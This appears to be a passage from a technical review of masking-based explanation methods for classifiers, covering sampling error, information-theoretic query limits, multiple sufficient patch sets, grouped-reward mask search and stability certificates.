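Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse grids partly because a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate. Smaller cells usually have smaller effects, which are harder to tell apart, though the number of possible masks doesn't directly affect the sampling error of one average. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. If about 2,000 masks keep a given cell and the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the cell's score has a standard error of at least about 0.007. That is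 precise enough to rank cells whose effects differ by 0.05, but not by 0.005.

Taking more samples doesn't make different methods agree, because each method converges to its own quantity. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference value and the distribution of the random masks, and want studies to report these choices.

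### How much a query can reveal

Karakaya and Ercetin use information theory to ask how many model runs any method needs. They treat the explanation as a message, each masked run (a query) as one use of a noisy channel, and the explanation method as a decoder that reconstructs the message from the outputs. If the message is which k of d features matter, and every set of k features is equally likely, it contains

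H = log₂(number of sets of k features out of d)

bits. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of 64 regions, which makes 32 bits. Choosing 8 of 256 takes 48.5 bits.

In the simplest case, each query returns only yes or no, so twenty queries have about a million possible sequences of answers. A decoder outputs one set for each sequence, so no decoder can be right for more than about a million of the 4.4 billion sets.

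Real outputs are numbers, which can carry more than one bit, but noise limits how much. If the output is linear in the mask and has Gaussian noise, a query supplies at most

½ · log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. With equal variances this is half a bit, so identifying 8 of 64 regions takes at least 64 queries, and 8 of 256 at least 97.

The general theorem compares the rate R = H/T, where T is the number of queries, with the capacity C, the most information per query that any way of choosing masks can obtain. If R is greater than C, the probability of naming the wrong set is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it approaches 1 as T grows. This holds for every decoder, including methods that choose each mask based on earlier outputs. The theorem describes problems where the number of candidate sets grows with T, which keeps R fixed. For a single image, the number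 of candidates is fixed, so enough extra queries bring R below C.

These minimums are small compared with the numbers of queries people use. By the same formula, 4,000 queries would be too few to identify 8 of 64 regions only if the noise had about 100 times the variance of the signal. Grading every region requires more information than picking out a few, since placing each of 64 regions on an eight-level scale takes 3 bits per region, or 192 bits in total. Karakaya and Ercetin use this difference to explain why KernelSHAP, which estimates every coefficient, needs more queries than LIME when few features matter.

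### Testing the query-channel theory

Karakaya and Ercetin's main experiment is a simulation with 12 features, two of which matter. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits of information. A decoder that fits a regression to every pair began to succeed at about the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6 bits. A decoder like LIME's needed more queries, and one like KernelSHAP's needed the most. Some unreliable explanations therefore come from how a method analyses the outputs, not from a lack of information in them.

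They also claim the converse, that the exhaustive decoder succeeds whenever the rate is below capacity. Their capacity is too high for this to hold, because it also counts information about how much each feature matters. In the simulation, a query that keeps all 12 features supplies 3.8 bits about the coefficients, but it reveals only the sum of the two that matter, not which two they are. Their limit is therefore a valid minimum number of queries, but using that many doesn't guarantee success.

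Another experiment uses a photograph of an astronaut and replaces the neural network with a function that sums the brightness inside the face and adds random noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions, but the match worsened sharply as the number approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the growing number of bits. But the decoder fits one coefficient per region, and such a regression becomes unreliable when there are about as many coefficients as queries, even if the outputs contain enough information for a better decoder.

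The calculations for LIME and KernelSHAP assume that the response is close to linear, and treat any departure from linearity as noise. In the four-feature model, the best linear formula explains 73 per cent of the variation in the output. The rest comes from the interaction between A and B, which is not random, since keeping {A,B} gives 0.9 on every run. A decoder that allowed for interactions could use this information, so treating it as noise understates how much can be learned from the queries. Interactions do limit linear methods as noise would, however. When Karakaya and Ercetin removed all random noise from a simulation and added interactions between features, neither of their linear decoders could bring its error rate to zero.

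The assumption that there is a single correct set matters more. Running all 16 masks reveals everything about the four-feature model, but {C} and {A,B} both preserve the prediction, so no number of queries can determine which one is correct.

### How often images have several answers

*One Explanation is Not Enough* divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets of patches. A set counted as sufficient if the VGG network kept at least 90 per cent of its original confidence when all the other patches were black. A beam search built up the sets, using a heatmap to decide which patches to try. About 80 per cent of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer.

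With the widest beam, the search found two or more sets with no patch in common in 18 per cent of images, and in 31 per cent when the sets could share one patch. These figures fit poorly with the paper's averages of about two and about five sets per image. If 79 per cent of images have only one set, as the paper's breakdown shows, the average can't be close to two. The percentages are more cautious than the averages, and they probably miss some sets, because widening the beam from 3 to 15 raised the no-overlap figure from 13 to 18 per cent. They also depend on the reference value, since the search explained more images with the same number of patches when blur replaced black.

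The paper introduces structured attention graphs to present several answers at once. A graph starts from up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the same set with one patch removed and the network's new confidence. It keeps removing patches until the confidence falls below 40 per cent. Readers can see the alternatives and which patches each one needs.

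In a study with 60 students, each participant saw pairs of partly covered images and chose the one that the network would classify with more confidence. Participants given graphs answered an average of 8.6 of 10 questions correctly, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people without an explanation were right 57 per cent of the time, so a single heatmap did not help. The graphs took longer to read. They also had an advantage in this test because they list the network's confidence for combinations of patches, which is close to what the questions asked. Clicking on an option also highlighted the combinations that overlapped with it.

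### Why rewarding each mask separately misses some

One could try to find every minimal sufficient subset by training a network to propose masks and rewarding each one that preserves the prediction. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, prove for three kinds of training that this can't work in general if each mask's reward ignores the other proposals. They call a minimal sufficient subset a minimal witness, and they assume that adding features never breaks sufficiency.

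If training maximises the total reward, always proposing the same highest-scoring mask is optimal. With a size penalty in the four-feature model, that mask is {C}, so {A,B} never appears.

Other methods propose each mask with a probability proportional to its reward. They fail when the reward depends only on the mask and whether it preserves the prediction. Suppose the minimal sufficient subsets are {A,B} and {C} in one model, while in another A is enough without B, so they are {A} and {C}. The mask {A,B} preserves the prediction in both models, so its reward is the same in both. If that reward is zero, the method misses {A,B} in the first model, and if it is positive, the method keeps proposing {A,B} in the second, where B is unnecessary.

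Finally, if training rewards only the overall success rate, proposing all the features will always succeed without finding a minimal subset.

Tsui and colleagues instead reward masks in groups. When a mask succeeds, every larger set that contains it must be sufficient too, so the mask certifies all of those sets. Its reward is the share of certified sets that the group would lose without it. Suppose a group for the four-feature model proposes three masks, and all 16 possible sets count equally:

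| Proposed mask | Sets it certifies | Sets the group would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| {C} | 8 | 4 |
| {A,B} | 4 | 2 |
| {B,C} | 4 | 0 |

{B,C} gets no reward because {C} certifies every set that {B,C} certifies. {A,B} gets a reward, although it is larger than {C}, because it certifies two sets that {C} does not. If the group had not contained {C}, {B,C} would also have got a reward, which would have guided the network towards sufficient masks before it found {C}.

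None of the experiments uses masks over a model's inputs. On logical formulas with 14 variables and about 18 minimal sets each, the method found 67 per cent of the sets, while the best alternatives found 24 per cent. These formulas were small enough to solve by brute force, since 14 variables have only 16,384 subsets, fewer than the 36,864 checks each formula received during training in one test. The method could be more useful when one trained network handles many cases. On chemical reactions, it found 50 per cent of the minimal sets of conditions for the pairs of molecules it was trained on, and 48 per cent for new pairs.

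Another experiment looked for sets of components that are enough to reproduce a language model's behaviour. It found an average of 8.9 different sets for each exam subject. For one subject, 14 sets used a total of 189 components, but only 7 components appeared in all 14. The experiment also tested the assumption that a sufficient set stays sufficient when components are added. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to sets that had passed, 83 per cent of the expanded sets failed on the smaller of two language models and 56 per cent failed on the larger. The method still found useful sets, but finding one did not guarantee that every larger set containing it would also be sufficient.

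### Certificates for adding features

An explanation is hard to trust if revealing a little more of the input changes the prediction. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give the example of a classifier that still recognised a goldfish in a masked photograph but predicted "axolotl" when one more patch was restored.

They call a mask stable if the prediction stays the same whichever hidden features an analyst restores. Checking this directly takes 2^(d−k) runs for a mask that keeps k of d features, so they define two weaker properties. A mask is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if removing any r or fewer unselected features from the full input leaves the prediction unchanged.

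To prove these properties, Xue and colleagues change the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier averages the original's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Restoring one hidden feature matters only when the random mask keeps it, so it can change any class probability by at most λ. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the masked input, the prediction can't change until the gap between them closes, which gives a certified radius of

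r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = ¼, the radius is 1.4, so any one feature can be added safely. Lowering λ to ⅛ would raise the radius to 2.8 if the probabilities stayed the same. A carefully arranged set of 64 random masks gives the average exactly, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. Stronger smoothing also hides more of each input, which lowers accuracy, especially for the ResNet50 image network. The certified radius is also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions to a mask that would change the prediction, they often found none, even when restoring up to half the input.

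Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, developed a test that works on the original model. They define the stability rate as the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged, and estimate it from random additions. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the test needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

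samples. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs, whatever the number of features. If the aim is only to show that failures are rare, 59 random additions without a single failure are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 5 per cent of additions change the prediction.

This test can still miss a few harmful additions. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and kept the top 49, leaving 147 hidden. If exactly one hidden patch would change the prediction, 59 random additions of at most one patch would miss it about two times in three. Testing all 147 patches individually would always find it. For larger radii, almost all random additions are close to the maximum size, so a high stability rate for additions of up to ten patches is weak evidence about the effect of adding one or two.

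On image networks, masks from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than masks from gradient-based methods, and all of these had higher rates than random masks. The methods were harder to tell apart on the language model RoBERTa. Both kinds of guarantee compare the prediction from the enlarged mask with the prediction from the original mask, not with the prediction from the full input, so a mask that produces the wrong class can be perfectly stable. An analyst has to check separately that the mask preserves the original prediction.

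### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to repeat the method with several random seeds. Five runs are often too few to reveal an alternative. If a search finds {C} nine times in ten and {A,B} otherwise, five runs miss {A,B} 59 per cent of the time. If an alternative appears in a fifth of runs, ten runs miss it about 11 per cent of the time.

The next step is to measure how much the masks overlap, for example by dividing the number of features that two masks share by the number that appear in either. The result needs a comparison with chance, because two random choices of 8 regions out of 64 share one region on average, while two random choices of 49 patches out of 196 share about 12.

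The model's output on each mask helps to distinguish between possible causes of low overlap. If the masks differ but all preserve the prediction at a similar size, they are probably genuine alternatives. If some preserve it much worse or need many more features, those runs probably stopped at a local optimum. Sampling more masks per run also helps, because differences caused by sampling noise should shrink while genuine alternatives remain.

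Averaging the masks from different runs is risky when different sets of features can explain the same prediction. If half the runs give {C} and half give {A,B}, the average mask is 0.5 for all three features. A cut-off just below 0.5 keeps all three, which is more than either explanation needs, and a cut-off just above 0.5 keeps none. Reporting each set along with how often it appeared avoids this problem.

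A user can also look for alternatives by hiding features from the set already found and searching again. In the four-feature model, hiding C after finding {C} leads to {A,B}. Any other minimal set would remain intact after hiding either A and C or B and C, but the prediction is lost in both cases. The list is therefore complete, provided that adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The number of combinations grows quickly, and after finding five non-overlapping sets of eight features, a user would have to try 32,768 ways of hiding one feature from each.
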